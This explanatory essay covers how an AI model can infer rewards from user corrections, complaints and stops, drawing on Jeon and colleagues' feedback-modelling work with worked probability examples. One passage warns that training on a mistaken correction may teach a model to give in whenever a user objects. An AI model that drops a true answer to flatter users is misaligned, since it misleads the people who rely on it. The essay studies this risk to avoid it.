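Suppose the assistant says the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the user replies, "You should have said Sydney." The user probably wants the true answer and is mistaken about what it is, so the correction would mislead anyone who took it as a preference for Sydney over the true answer.

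A mistaken user evaluates X using their own beliefs:

$$\sum_s P_{\text{user}}(s)\; r(X, s)$$

This is the expression for judging by what was knowable, with the user's beliefs replacing what was known. The learner should use $P_{\text{user}}$ to infer the reward r from the correction, then use its own best evidence about the world to decide what to say. If r rewards true answers, the assistant should still say Canberra.

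A correction is also some evidence about the facts, and how much it should change the assistant's view depends on how sure the assistant already is. Suppose users who are right about a fact correct the assistant half the time, and 5% of users make a particular wrong correction. If the assistant is 90% sure that a museum closes at five, and the user says it should have said six, the probability of six rises from 10% to 53%, so the assistant should check. If it is 99.99% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the same kind of correction raises the probability of Sydney to only 0.1%.

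A single correction can't show whether the user wants the truth or wants agreement. The assistant could show the user a reliable source. A user who wants the truth and trusts the source should withdraw the correction, while one who wants agreement has no reason to. But a user who wants the truth and distrusts the source won't withdraw it either. If the developer trains on "Sydney is better than Canberra" without distinguishing between wanting the truth and wanting agreement, the model may learn the false answer, or learn to give in whenever a user objects.

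Other corrections accurately reflect one person's taste but not other people's. Suppose ten users each shorten 20 emails, and 90 users each lengthen one. In the pooled log, 69% of the corrections favour shorter emails, although 90% of the users wanted longer ones. Giving each user equal weight would correct this imbalance, and learning a separate reward for each user would avoid combining conflicting preferences. Neither remedy provides information about users who never correct the assistant, and a separate reward learned from one or two corrections will be very uncertain.

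An output can affect people who aren't its users. If a user says "you should have told the client that the courier lost it", and the courier didn't, the correction is good evidence of what the user wants but no evidence that the client would be better off. Jeon and colleagues point out that adapting to end users takes control away from designers. They think this may be desirable for home robots, but not for self-driving cars, where designers may need to fix some constraints in advance. They say that combining the preferences of several parties ethically is an open problem.

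### The choice to correct at all

A user who dislikes an answer can correct it, complain, stop the assistant or say nothing. Jeon and colleagues model this meta-choice as a Boltzmann choice with its own rationality parameter, β₀, so in their model it is also evidence about the reward.

Suppose a user stops the assistant while it is drafting an angry reply to a client. The user might have been happy with a softer reply, or might not want to reply at all. Let stopping be worth 0 and the angry reply −2. A softer reply is worth 2 to a user who wants one and −2 to a user who wants no reply. If the learner considers only stopping and continuing, both users are equally likely to stop the assistant, so the learner can't tell from the stop which one it has. If it also considers that the user could have softened the draft, then with β₀ at 1, a user who wants a softer reply stops the assistant 12% of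 the time, and a user who wants no reply stops it 79% of the time. The stop then raises the probability that the user wants no reply from 50% to 87%.

The switch-off in their lava experiment was informative for the same reason, but the inference holds only if the person considered the alternatives. If the user stopped the assistant because they had to leave, or didn't know they could edit the draft, the 87% is unjustified.

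A complaint has to be interpreted differently from a correction, because it doesn't name a better output. Jeon and colleagues treat punishment as a preference for the output the person expected over the one they got, citing evidence that people reward and punish robots relative to their expectations. A user who has come to expect excellent drafts may complain about one that a new user would accept, so a developer can't conclude from a rise in complaints that the assistant has got worse.

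Complaining instead of stating X can also reveal what the user knows. Someone who says only "that's wrong" may not know the right answer, while someone who supplies X thinks they do. The meta-choice model has no term for the user's knowledge or for the effort of writing X, so a learner that applied it to complaints would mistake ignorance or lack of time for a preference.

The assistant can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Jeon and colleagues propose picking the kind from which the learner should learn the most about the reward, while accounting for how much of the person's time it takes. In the environments they tested, demonstrations worked best at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. For the angry email, the assistant could ask whether the user wants a softer reply or none at all.
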